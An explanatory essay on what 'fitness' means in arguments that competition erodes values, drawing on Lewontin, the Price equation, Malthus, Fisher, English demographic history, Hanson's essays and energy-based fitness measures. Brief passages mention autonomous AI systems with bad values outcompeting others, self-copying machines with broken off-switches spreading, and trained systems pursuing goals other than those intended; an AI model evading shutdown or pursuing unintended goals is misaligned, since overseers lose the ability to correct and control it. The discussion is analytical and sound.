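# What Counts as Fitness in Arguments That Competition Erodes Values: Offspring, Profit, Copies and Resources

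## What an argument about competition must say it is counting

A value-erosion argument is an argument that competition will, over time, shrink or remove values that do not help their holders compete. These values are things people care about and give something up for, such as leisure, art, kindness to strangers, and honesty when lying would benefit them. Writers have applied the argument to families, firms, investors and colonies in space, and Nick Bostrom applied it to software copies of human minds in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. *Value erosion*, a short entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, describes the danger that countries, companies or autonomous AI systems with bad values will outcompete the others and spread. The entry takes this definition from the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

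The spread of farming is a good historical example. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives this account as a plausible reading of the evidence. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. But early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change. Farming societies therefore did better than foragers if the argument counts land, but worse if it counts health.

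Anyone who argues that competition erodes values has to name a unit and a currency. The unit is the thing that competes, such as a person, a firm, a copy of a program or a culture. The currency is the quantity that measures success, such as surviving offspring, profit, share of total wealth, number of copies, energy captured or speed of expansion. Fitness is a unit's expected success in a stated currency over a stated time, compared with its rivals. The farmers had high fitness in the currency of territory, but no one can say whether they were fit without naming a currency.

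### The general form

Without its subject matter, the argument goes like this:

1. Variation: the units hold different values.
2. Effect on success: some of those values lower their holders' success in the currency.
3. Transmission: a unit's successors tend to hold the values that it held.
4. Scarcity: the units compete for something limited, so that one unit's gain squeezes another.
5. Time: all this goes on long enough for small differences to add up.
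6. Therefore the less competitive values dwindle, and in the end disappear.

Every step of the argument must use the same unit, such as a person or a firm, and the same currency, such as money or children. Suppose frugal people grow rich, big firms buy out small ones, and children resemble their parents. Nothing follows yet about the future of frugality, because rich people may have few children, and a firm may be lavish even if its owners are frugal. The time step also depends on the unit, since fifty generations take about 1,250 years for people and about a day for fast-growing bacteria.

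### Lewontin's conditions

The steps on variation, success and transmission come from evolutionary biology. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers Lewontin's later wording, which requires that a trait varies, that it is inherited, and that its variants leave different numbers of offspring. The later wording is better because a trait can spread without fitness being heritable. If tall people have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if its tall members no longer have more children than the rest.

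The list does not mention genes. Lewontin notes that cultural inheritance would do as well, and that the same reasoning covers molecules, cells, populations and whole species, so economists and futurists are entitled to borrow it. Selection can therefore act on several units at once, and in opposite directions. When Australia introduced the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, the virus at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Over the following years the wild virus became milder. Mosquitoes carry it from rabbit to rabbit but do not bite dead rabbits, so a strain that killed its host quickly soon lost its chance to spread. Mildness gave a virus particle no advantage over others inside the same rabbit, but it gave the whole population inside that rabbit a large advantage over the populations in other rabbits. In the same way, generosity may put a person at a disadvantage and still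 help her town to outgrow the next one.

The thing that competes may also differ from the thing that multiplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* reports that biologists and philosophers separate replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which deal with their environment as single units and succeed or fail in it. Firms compete for customers, for example, but the thing that spreads through an industry may be a way of running a warehouse.

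Lewontin's three conditions are not quite sufficient for evolution, though he said they were. Godfrey-Smith describes a counterexample by the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. Twelve individuals differ in wealth, the richest have the most offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable (0.74, where 1 would mean that any difference between two parents reappears in full between their offspring). But offspring also tend to end up a little poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel exactly, so the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last even though all three conditions hold.

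### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s shows what the three conditions leave out. Let z stand for how strongly a unit holds some value, and z̄ for the population's average. Let w be the unit's relative fitness, meaning its success in the chosen currency divided by the average success. Let Δz be the difference between a unit's successors and the unit itself, so that a mother who scores 1 and whose children average 0.8 has a Δz of −0.2. Then the change in the average from one generation to the next is

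Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance term, Cov(w, z), is the part due to selection. It is negative when holders of the value have lower fitness than average. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average change in z between units and their successors, weighted by fitness, so a unit without successors contributes nothing.

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank 2012) defines q as the share of the population that belongs to a type, and q′ as the share of the next generation that descends from that type. Fitness, w, links the two through q′ = qw. If z is a type's trait value and z′ is the average value among its descendants, the change in the population average is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z splits this change into Σ(q′ − q)z, which is the covariance, and Σq′(z′ − z), which is the transmission term.

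The equation is only algebra, so it holds for any two populations linked by descent and yields no predictions by itself. The biologist Martin Nowak and the journalist Roger Highfield complained that it fools people into believing they have built a model. Frank agrees that the equation is a mathematical identity and thinks it is useful for that reason, as a way of separating selection from everything else. He adds that following a population over many generations takes further assumptions. The equation holds whether kindness dies out or takes over, so anyone who forecasts either outcome must supply the fitnesses, how kindness is passed on, and a reason to expect both to last.

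### A worked example

Suppose half of a population holds a value that makes its holders leave fewer successors, with a fitness of 1.0 against 1.1 for their rivals. Each member has one parent. In one version, transmission is perfect. In the other, 5% of the rivals' children adopt the value in each generation, perhaps at school or from books, and all the holders' children keep it. The holders' share then changes as follows.

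| Generation | Perfect transmission | 5% of rivals' children adopt the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 51.9% |
| 25 | 8.4% | 53.5% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 54.5% |

With perfect transmission, the ratio of holders to rivals shrinks by a factor of 1.1 every generation, or about 117 over 50 generations. With adoption, the holders' share rises slowly and settles at 55%. In the Price equation, the covariance term is −2.4 percentage points in the first generation and the transmission term is +2.6, so the share grows. At a share of 55%, both terms are just under 2.4 points in size and they cancel. The holders still have a 10% disadvantage, but adoption offsets it. Frank (2011) treats this kind of balance between selection and transmission as a general result in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*.

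The 55% depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If 5% of the holders' children also drop the value each generation, so that switching favours neither side, the share settles near 32%, which is still far from extinction. If instead the rivals' children can pick up the value only from people who hold it, fewer of them convert as holders become rare, and the share can settle only at zero or 100%. The value takes over if conversion outweighs the loss from having fewer successors, and dies out if it does not. A defender of the erosion argument should therefore ask where the converts come from, because a value that people keep rediscovering for themselves is much harder to eliminate than one they can get only from people who already hold it.

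The example also keeps the disadvantage fixed at 10% for fifty generations. Lewontin points out that different types can coexist indefinitely when the rarer one does better, and some values may well work like that. Honest traders, for example, might be worth more when there are few of them. Circumstances also change, and Assadi argues that technology now moves too fast for any one set of practices to displace all the others before the conditions that favoured it are gone, but that selection could catch up if technical progress slowed or stopped.

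### Expected success and actual success

Fitness, as defined above, is expected success. Philosophers call this the propensity interpretation, on which fitness is a tendency, just as a fair coin tends to land heads half the time whatever happens on the next ten throws. In the standard example, two identical twins are equally fit, but one happens to leave more children. Distinguishing expected from actual success is also the usual defence against the charge that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, argues that evolutionary theory is not committed to any view about the twins, because it deals with the fitness of traits and only derivatively with that of individuals. Arguments about value erosion should likewise be about how holders of a value fare on average, and the bankruptcy of one generous firm is weak evidence about that.

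Luck matters most when a type is rare. In the essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI risk writer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the standard estimate that a new mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. Otherwise it disappears, despite its advantage.

Actual success can also mislead when a trait accompanies success without causing it. Suppose a religious community has large families because its teaching favours them, and its members also sing hymns. Hymn-singing will spread with the community, and the covariance term for it will be positive, though it produces no children. Godfrey-Smith deals with such cases by requiring that differences in a trait help to cause the differences in reproduction before the trait counts as evolving by natural selection. Conversely, a harmless value may vanish because the people who held it lost for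 some unrelated reason.

An argument about competition must also say over what period it is counting. Sober (2001), in *Two Faces of Fitness*, follows earlier critics of the propensity view in asking why a definition of fitness should stop at one generation. Godfrey-Smith gives a simple case in which counting offspring misleads even within one generation. Every individual of two types splits into two, so offspring per individual are equal, but one type splits every day and the other every two days. After ten days the fast type has grown 1,024-fold and the slow type 32-fold.

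### Sorting and cumulative selection

In the worked example, selection only sorts, meaning that it changes the proportions of two types that were there from the start, and no new value appears. Building something that nobody started with requires cumulative selection, which is selection repeated over many generations as new heritable variation keeps arriving.

(Usage varies. Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, use "sorting" for the bare fact that some kinds of thing survive and multiply more than others, whatever the cause.)

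Yudkowsky's essay criticizes people who treat selective survival as enough to produce complex adaptation. He grants that incompetent firms go bankrupt. But stars that explode early are also missing from the night sky, and nobody expects future stars to develop machinery for lasting longer, because stars do not pass on their features. Complex adaptation requires faithful copying over long stretches, substantial variation, a lasting link between that variation and reproduction, and rapid population turnover, all sustained for many generations. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) make a similar distinction in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*. In subset selection, such as a wave of bankruptcies, the survivors are some of the original members, and each round reduces variation until the process stops. Generative selection involves copying with errors and recombination, so it creates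 new variation and can continue indefinitely.

This hurts the erosion argument less than it may seem to, because a single step of selection can be enough, as a reader replied under Yudkowsky's essay. If one self-copying machine in a large population has a broken off-switch, its descendants will outnumber the others without any new design. Likewise, competition can drive out kindness if an unkind type already exists, does better and reliably passes on its unkindness. Cumulative selection is necessary only for stronger predictions, such as that competition will produce agents more single-minded than any alive today. Sorting existing types cannot produce such agents, because the winner can be no more single-minded than the most single-minded competitor at the start.

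### Share loss and absolute loss

Selection concerns proportions. Suppose 1,000 holders of a value each leave exactly one successor, a fitness of 1.0, while 1,000 rivals leave an average of 1.1. With unlimited room and perfect transmission, after fifty generations there are about 117,000 rivals and still 1,000 holders, whose share has fallen below 1%. If the total population is instead capped at 2,000, the shares are the same but only 17 holders remain.

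Lewontin notes that natural selection does not need scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use and neither takes food from the other. Without scarcity, the argument proves only share loss, meaning that a type becomes a smaller fraction of the total, which can happen even if its numbers don't fall. The argument needs scarcity to prove absolute loss, a fall in the numbers themselves, and many statements of it move from share loss to absolute loss without comment.

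Which of the two to worry about depends on the value. A monastery that wants to pray in peace loses nothing when a city grows up around it, provided nobody wants its land. People who want no one anywhere to keep slaves lose a great deal as their share falls, because they need influence over everyone else.

Relative success is also a poor guide to how well the population does as a whole. Lewontin complains that geneticists regularly confuse the two. In his example, selection between individuals favours herbivores that gather food ever faster and more wastefully, until at the extreme the species exhausts its food and goes extinct.

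### Four questions

Four questions, then, for any version of the argument:

1. What is the unit? Where selection acts on more than one, as with the virus and the rabbits, which of them decides the outcome?
2. What is the currency, and over what period does anyone measure it?
3. What carries values forward: genes, upbringing, imitation, contracts, exact copying? How much slips in each round, and in which direction?
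4. What ends the process? Variation may run out, or transmission may come to balance selection. Yudkowsky suggests that self-copying machines with encrypted instructions would scarcely evolve at all, since almost no error could pass to the next generation. Assadi lists three political conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its rivals and live as it likes.

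## Offspring: what Malthus and Darwin counted, and why births and wealth came apart

The oldest ancestor of these arguments comes from the English clergyman Thomas Malthus, who compared the growth of population with the growth of the food supply. He wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) to answer writers who expected society to keep improving without limit. The population of the United States, where land was plentiful, had doubled in twenty-five years. Malthus thought that farmers could at best add the same fixed amount to the food supply in each such period. If population and food both start at 1 and grow at these rates, after 225 years the population is 512 and the food supply is 10.

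Malthus described why a population cannot outgrow its food supply for long. When a country's population grows a little faster than its harvest, more labourers compete for work, so wages fall, while greater demand for food raises its price. The poor live worse and put off marriage, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to clear new land until the food supply catches up. Labourers are then fairly comfortable, and the population starts to grow again. Living standards therefore swing around the level at which people just replace themselves.

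This conclusion is about how well people live. Nobody in the argument leaves more children because of a trait that those children inherit, so no type of person can displace another. In a later chapter, Malthus allowed that size, strength and perhaps longevity pass from parents to children to some degree, and he joked about the Bickerstaffs, a fictional family who had made themselves taller by prudent marriages. But he did not expect such marriages to become common, and he did not use the idea in his argument.

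### Darwin adds inheritance

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin applied Malthus's arithmetic to every living thing. He estimated that one pair of elephants, which he believed to be the slowest-breeding animals, could have fifteen million living descendants after five centuries. Since no country could hold such numbers, most of the young must die. Darwin then added heritable variation, which Malthus had left out and Lewontin's conditions require, so helpful variations accumulate and the others disappear.

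Darwin counted surviving offspring. His "struggle for existence" covered "success in leaving progeny" as well as staying alive, and he distinguished this success from the number of births. An ostrich lays twenty eggs and a condor two, yet condors may be more numerous in the same country. Darwin marked 357 weed seedlings as they came up on a small plot he had dug and cleared, and slugs, insects and other causes destroyed 295 of them. A tree that lives for a thousand years needs to produce only one seed in that time to replace itself, provided the seed survives and lands in a good place.

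Malthus's conclusion and Darwin's can each be true without the other. A population of identical people can be hungry, and a well-fed, growing population can still change in its make-up, like the bacteria with more broth than they can use. Darwin also noted that the pressure falls harder on animals and plants than on people, because people can grow more food and hold back from marrying. In the following two centuries people did far more of both than Malthus had thought likely.

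### Fisher's growth rate

A count of surviving offspring ignores when they arrive, as in Godfrey-Smith's case of the two types that split at different speeds. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher dealt with this in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Let l(x) be the chance that a newborn is still alive at age x, and b(x) the rate at which those alive at that age have offspring. Fisher's Malthusian parameter is the number m that solves

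∫ e^(−mx) l(x) b(x) dx = 1

with the integral running over all ages. A population whose birth and death rates stay fixed will eventually grow at the rate m, and a heritable type with a higher m will displace one with a lower m.

Fisher explained the formula by comparing a birth to a loan. A newborn receives a life and repays it later by having children. The parameter m is the interest rate at which these repayments exactly settle the debt. When m is positive, children born earlier count for more.

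To see how much timing matters, suppose that every woman survives and has all her daughters at a single age.

| Daughters per woman | Mother's age | m per year | Newest generation after 600 years, per original woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3.5% | 1.07 billion |
| 2 | 30 | 2.3% | 1.05 million |
| 3 | 30 | 3.7% | 3.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 20 | −1.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 30 | −0.7% | 0.012 |

A ten-year delay reduces the second type's numbers by a factor of about a thousand, though a third daughter more than makes up for it. When families are too small to replace themselves, delay is an advantage because the population passes through fewer shrinking generations. Whether early or late motherhood is fitter therefore depends on whether the population is growing.

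In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton extended the count beyond a creature's own children, because a gene can also spread by helping relatives who carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule says that a gene for helping will spread if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and relative (one half for full sisters), b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. By this rule, a gene that leads a woman to forgo one child so that her sister can raise three more will spread, since half of three is more than one. This measure, called inclusive fitness, counts only the extra children that the help produced, so nephews who would have existed anyway add nothing to an aunt's fitness. Relatedness has a definite value only because sexual reproduction passes on half of each parent's genes, and no such fixed fraction exists for a parent's religion or taste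 in music.

### When resources become children

Fisher's formula takes birth and death rates as given, but arguments about competition usually include a claim about what causes them. In a poor society the obvious candidate is resources, since richer families eat better, marry earlier and lose fewer children. The step from wealth to descendants is a conversion from one measure of success to another, and much of what follows depends on whether it holds.

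Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, built an economic model in which population size depends on the available resources and preferences pass from one generation to the next. In equilibrium, every remaining agent has the preferences that maximize biological fitness under the resource constraints, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain.

In a toy version, two types of people farm a plain that yields 8,000 sacks of grain a year. The musical type spends part of its income on instruments and festivals, and needs 10 sacks a head to raise enough children to replace itself. The frugal type needs only 8. On their own, the musical people would level off at 800. Once frugal people arrive, they multiply until there are only 8 sacks a head, but below 10 the musical people fail to replace themselves. The plain ends up with 1,000 frugal people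 and no musical ones. The musical type suffers absolute loss as well as share loss. If the musical people owned half the land and could keep others off it, they could sustain a population of 400 indefinitely.

In Hansson and Stuart's model, though, the surviving agents follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, the rate that gives the highest lasting consumption per head. They act as if they gave every future generation's well-being the same weight as their own. So competition in offspring may remove the festivals and still favour people who care about posterity.

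Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, compares the result with evidence and notes that savings rates in developed Western countries are well below the golden rule. Hansson and Stuart also used population growth in European countries since 1500 to estimate a discount rate, the rate at which people should value later benefits less. Their estimate was between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins points out that the upper figure assumes preferences can evolve fast enough to track such recent growth rates. The model also implies that harsh winters select for saving and hard work, which Hansson and Stuart suggest may be why people in cold regions escaped Malthusian poverty first. Collins finds this hard to reconcile with the usual Malthusian account, in which better technology leads to denser population.

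The prediction about patience also depends on what passes from parent to child. In a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson (1997), who is not the Hansson cited above, attributes to the paper a discount of a factor of two per generation, though its abstract describes an undiscounted sum. Such a discount has a simple genetic rationale, since a child carries half of a parent's genes and a grandchild a quarter. A lineage that copied itself whole would have no reason to discount in this way. Hanson therefore expected the longer horizon of asexual reproduction to win out as people found more ways to pass on information without sex.

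### English wills and parish registers

*Survival of the Richest* (2006), by the economic historians Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton, uses English wills from 1585 to 1638 to test whether richer men left more children. A will shows roughly how rich a man was and which of his children were still alive, and surviving children are close to what Darwin counted. The richest testators left twice as many children as the poorest, and Clark and Hamilton trace the pattern back to at least 1250. Since the economy hardly grew, there were not enough good positions for all these children, so most social mobility was downward, with descendants of the rich filling the ranks below them.

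In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark argued that this process spread patience, thrift and a habit of hard work through English society and helped to start the Industrial Revolution. He left open whether the traits were passed on through upbringing or genes. But wills do not record patience, so the claim that it was passed on is conjecture. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objected that children inherit only part of their parents' advantages, so little would be left after a few generations. Her objection is strong if the traits depended on upbringing but weaker if they were genetic, because a rich man's genes spread thinly over his descendants without disappearing, and the population's average keeps the gain.

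Counts of descendants by class can also mislead if they leave out people who never married and couples who had no children. *Childlessness, celibacy and net fertility in pre-industrial England* (2019), by David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Jacob Weisdorf, includes both groups and finds them more common among the elite. With both groups counted, the lower classes reproduced as fast as the elite, and the middle classes reproduced fastest. On this evidence, extra resources became extra descendants for part of the social scale, but not at the top.

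Birth counts can also be a misleading measure of fitness. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow Finnish families of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries over three generations. Among landless families, each further birth added less to a mother's fitness than the one before, because a smaller share of the children in large families grew up to have children themselves. Landowning families showed no such decline, since their resources helped more of their children grow up and have children of their own.

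### Richer families, fewer children

The link between wealth and family size did not last. Clark and Neil Cummins found in *Malthus to modernity* (2015) that the English middle and upper classes began having fewer children around the time of the Industrial Revolution, about a century before the national figures show a decline. Other countries followed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Demographers call the fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three the first demographic transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* notes that it happened while living standards were rising, which is puzzling because biologists expect animals to breed more when resources are abundant. The pattern also holds between families. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* finds that among Chilean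 women past childbearing age, who had 2.7 children on average, those of higher social position had fewer.

Rich parents who had fewer children may have ended up with more great-grandchildren because they could equip each child better. Biologists call the choice between having more children and investing more in each one the trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why this trade-off may have sharpened in modern economies. Children no longer work enough to cover their keep, fewer relatives help raise them, and skilled work requires long schooling, so siblings compete harder for their parents' money. Smaller families do seem to help the children. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* finds that the children of parents who stopped having babies early were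 taller on average at 21, even though those parents were often short.

Better-equipped children raise their parents' fitness only if they go on to leave more descendants. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether they do in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), which followed 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their families across four generations. People with few children and high social position had more successful descendants, judged by measures such as schooling and income. The benefit of a small family was greatest for those who were already well placed, perhaps because they had more to divide. But neither small families nor high position led to more descendants, and the number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants came later.

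This is the clearest evidence that the two measures of success have diverged, since the same behaviour in the same families raised one and lowered the other. But it covers less than a century in a country that was rich and at peace. The anthropologists James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed in 1999 that status is an advantage in rare disasters, when high-status lineages survive and others do not. If so, a study would have to cover a famine or an epidemic to detect the benefit. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* lists their work among several early attempts to explain low fertility with theory rather than data on what people do. The dispute continues, and *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, reports research on both sides.

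*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several explanations that do not claim the decline increases fitness. On the "adaptive lag" view, natural selection never gave people a psychology for choosing the best family size, because sex produced children without any such choice. Contraception has now separated sex from having children. Another view is that parents have an urge to invest in their children's skills, and this urge has no natural stopping point because wage labour rewards skill almost without limit.

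According to the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, evolution did not simply make people want to spread their genes, because no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is even more abstract. Selection instead worked on the actual consequences of many separate drives, so people ended up wanting sex, food and affection. Some writers on AI use this history as a warning that a system trained for one goal may end up pursuing others. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the analogy, arguing that the claim that evolution "optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness" is only loose shorthand. Genetic fitness is a measure of which genes spread, not a goal that anything was pursuing.

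### Hanson's dream time

Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* describes the result as a passing phase. Our distant ancestors lived in small, separate groups close to subsistence, where mistakes had serious consequences, and he expects our distant descendants to live in much the same way. Wealth protects people from their errors only during the short period in between. *Dreamtime Social Games*, posted ten years later on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes this period as the time when the capacity to hold and act on "crazy non-adaptive things" was "dialed to the max". Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution makes a related point about evolutionary disequilibrium.

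*The Delusional Future of Free Association*, in First Things, quotes his main example, the demographic transition, in which people "took far less than full advantage" of the chances to reproduce that their wealth gave them. The quoted passage also mentions medicine that does not improve health and education that does not make people more productive, which are failures of health and productivity rather than reproduction. A wasteful degree lowers someone's income, and in modern Sweden a lower income would not have meant fewer descendants. Calling all such behaviour non-adaptive assumes that wealth still leads to more descendants, a link that has broken down.

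Hanson thinks the phase will end because some groups never joined it. He cites the Hutterites, a communal Christian group in North America with very large families. *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?* gives figures for a similar case, a strictly religious Jewish village in New York State whose population rose from 7,400 in 1990 to 13,100 in 2000 and 18,300 in 2005. If such growth continued while other populations stayed the same size, these communities would eventually outnumber everyone else.

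But a village's growth also includes people who move in, and a community's growth depends on how many children stay. If couples in a group raise six children each and all of them stay, the group triples every generation. If half stay, it grows by half. If a third stay, it does not grow at all, and the two-thirds who leave add to the society outside. High fertility can also decline within the group. Hutterite women averaged about ten children in the middle of the twentieth century, and demographers have since recorded a steep decline. Hanson's confidence that present habits will be selected away requires the competing habit of having large families to last for many generations, even as the groups that have it grow. In Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Drift*, written just before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, he says he had not thought enough about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour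 might be. He now treats the question as one of cultural drift.

### Will descendants want descendants?

In the Overcoming Bias post *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson goes further and predicts that, with enough additional evolution, our descendants will know "directly and abstractly" that they value having many descendants. He argues that selection favours creatures that behave as though they held accurate beliefs and had this value. Humans do so through many habits and desires, which worked in the environments where they evolved and work less well elsewhere. A mind that knew it wanted descendants could work out the best means in any environment.

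He expects the prediction to hold for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under almost any political system. If a world government decided who might reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at winning its favour. Nor does the spread of an idea count as winning. Someone might persuade the whole world to use more purple, but if the people and habits that promote purple reproduce less than their rivals, purple will eventually decline. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution, which would take a strong civilization-wide government, and he thinks such a civilization might slowly rot. (In a note added the same day he allowed that some equilibria might reward both reproduction and other values, though these could be hard to keep going.)

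The weak step in the argument is from acting as if one valued descendants to knowing that one does. The groups with the largest families today mostly have them for religious reasons, and few of their members reason abstractly about descendants. Selection among the types that exist now would therefore favour religious people first. People who consciously maximize descendants would win only if conditions changed so often that religious rules kept failing. Hanson partly retreated in Overcoming Bias' *More On Evolved Values*. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and attract allies. Such a mind does better to profess loyalty to what its allies hold sacred, even if some hidden part of it aims at long-term influence. He now expects evolved values to look less foreign than he first thought.

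A reader who commented on the 2021 post accepted that evolution would probably produce beings who consciously pursue their long-run fitness, but objected to describing this as wanting more descendants. Even for genes, the right measure is inclusive fitness, which includes relatives who are not descendants. For future evolution that does not run on genes, the reader wrote, the relevant metric "depends on how reproduction works." This is a serious gap in the prediction, because if a being can copy itself whole, merge with another or buy a rival's memories, someone has to decide what counts as one descendant before anyone can want more of them. Another reader, under Hanson's later post, asked what exactly people are supposed to want reproduced, since nobody would be glad to have a million children who were mindless frogs.

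A further comment on the 2021 post suggests that measuring fitness by population and measuring it by territory might give different winners at the same time. Most future agents could be small and care mainly about copying themselves, while most territory belonged to agents that care about holding it. The commenter observes that poor families multiply while states grow larger.

### Genes are reliable and slow

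Offspring work best as a measure of fitness when the inherited trait is genetic. Each parent passes on half of its genes to a child whatever the child comes to believe, so a variant that raises the number of surviving children tends to spread even if every child leaves the community it was born into. Parents may fail to pass on their values, because children can adopt others from outside the family or reject the ones they learned at home. Malthus's remedy, later marriage, could spread by persuasion among unrelated people.

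Selection on genes is also slow. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues scored people in Iceland by the genetic variants that go with longer schooling, and found that those with high scores had fewer children and had them later. Among about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years, or perhaps 300 to 500 if, as the researchers estimate, the full genetic effect is two to three times larger. Meanwhile, Icelanders spent ever longer in school, and the average number of children per woman fell from more than four around 1960 to fewer than two today. A reader of Overcoming Bias' *On Evolved Values* noted that culture in general has varied much more widely than genes,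 and far faster than evolution can explain.

An argument that measures fitness by number of offspring can support a forecast about inherited dispositions over dozens of generations, provided the link between a disposition and family size stays the same. By Clark and Hamilton's count, the wealthy in England had larger families than the poor for about five hundred years, then lost that advantage within a few generations.

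## Energy and persistence: fitness without counting offspring

Some biologists measure success by the energy that organisms capture instead of the young they leave. Everything alive needs energy, so this measure can compare a bacterium with a whale. Captured energy also resembles the money and territory in other value-erosion arguments more closely than a count of offspring does. The idea goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. As *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* recounts, he argued in 1886 that living things struggle over the low entropy that sunlight makes available, which in modern terms is usable energy. He thought they do not struggle over raw materials or heat because both are plentiful.

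### Lotka's condition

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka turned this into a claim about the direction of natural selection. Organisms that capture energy well, and use it to preserve their species, become more common. If they only take energy from their rivals, the total flowing through living things stays the same. But if some energy is unused, organisms that can tap it multiply without taking any from others, and the total rises. The total can also rise if living matter turns over faster. American farms at the time grew food for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year, the same land would feed twice as many, with no more crop standing in the fields at any moment.

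Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make the flow of energy as large as the constraints allow, as long as an "unutilized residue of matter and available energy" remains. Where the supply is fixed, the organism that uses its energy most economically has the advantage. He would not immediately infer that evolution maximizes the flow, because selection can act only on the organisms that happen to arise. He thought it probable that suitable organisms would arise sooner or later, and he left the meaning of "constraints" for others to work out.

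Later writers often leave out these limits. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, from 2026, quotes Lotka's principle but stops just before his condition about unused energy. In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, the urban scientist Luís Bettencourt reads Lotka as equating fitness with the ability to draw energy from the environment, and holds that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Those laws guarantee that an organism without energy dies, but not that one with twice as much energy leaves more descendants.

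The claim that selection raises energy use is different from the claim that whatever uses the most energy wins. Suppose two types of deer share a valley with more grass than they can eat. A restless deer takes in 100 units of energy a day and burns 97, while a calm deer takes in 60 and burns 50. The calm deer has 10 units left for raising fawns and the restless deer has 3, so the calm type spreads. As the calm deer fill the valley, they may together eat far more grass than the old herd did, which is Lotka's result, even though the type that uses the most energy per deer has lost out.

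In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued that machines and organisms deliver the most power when they run below their maximum efficiency. The ecologist Douglas Glazier, in *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems* (2024), found few clear examples of this trade-off in living things and many cases in which power and efficiency rise together.

### Van Valen redefines fitness

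Lotka asked how selection affects energy. In *Energy and Evolution*, the biologist Leigh Van Valen (1976) defined fitness itself in terms of energy. An organism spends part of the energy it controls on staying alive and can put the rest into growth and reproduction. Van Valen called this remainder expansive energy and equated fitness with it.

He gave up counting individuals for several reasons. Suppose two seedlings of a grass that spreads by sending up new shoots each fill a field, and the shoots stay joined in one field but separate in the other. By a count of individuals, the separated grass is vastly fitter, though the two fields hardly differ. The same food could also support more animals if they were smaller, yet selection does not shrink every species. And a given food supply supports fewer warm-blooded animals than cold-blooded ones of the same size, because they use several times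 as much energy, yet warm-bloodedness has evolved at least twice.

The energy measure also covers things that grow without reproducing. When Van Valen wrote, the gene variants for blood group A were becoming rarer worldwide because they were uncommon in the fastest-growing populations. The populations grew at different rates for cultural reasons unrelated to blood groups, and no group had died out or split. Van Valen called this kind of growth "expansion" and counted it as a component of fitness that the usual theory had missed. A value can spread in the same way, as in the earlier example of hymn-singing.

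For a unit's fitness F over the long run he proposed

F = ∫ e(t) w(t) dt

where e(t) is the expansive energy the unit can expect to have at a future time t, and w(t) is a weight. The integral runs from the present onwards. In Fisher's formula for offspring, the rate at which later births lose value comes from the population's own growth. Van Valen called his weight arbitrary, and said he would choose a slow exponential decline. Someone who prefers a faster decline can get a different winner from the same facts.

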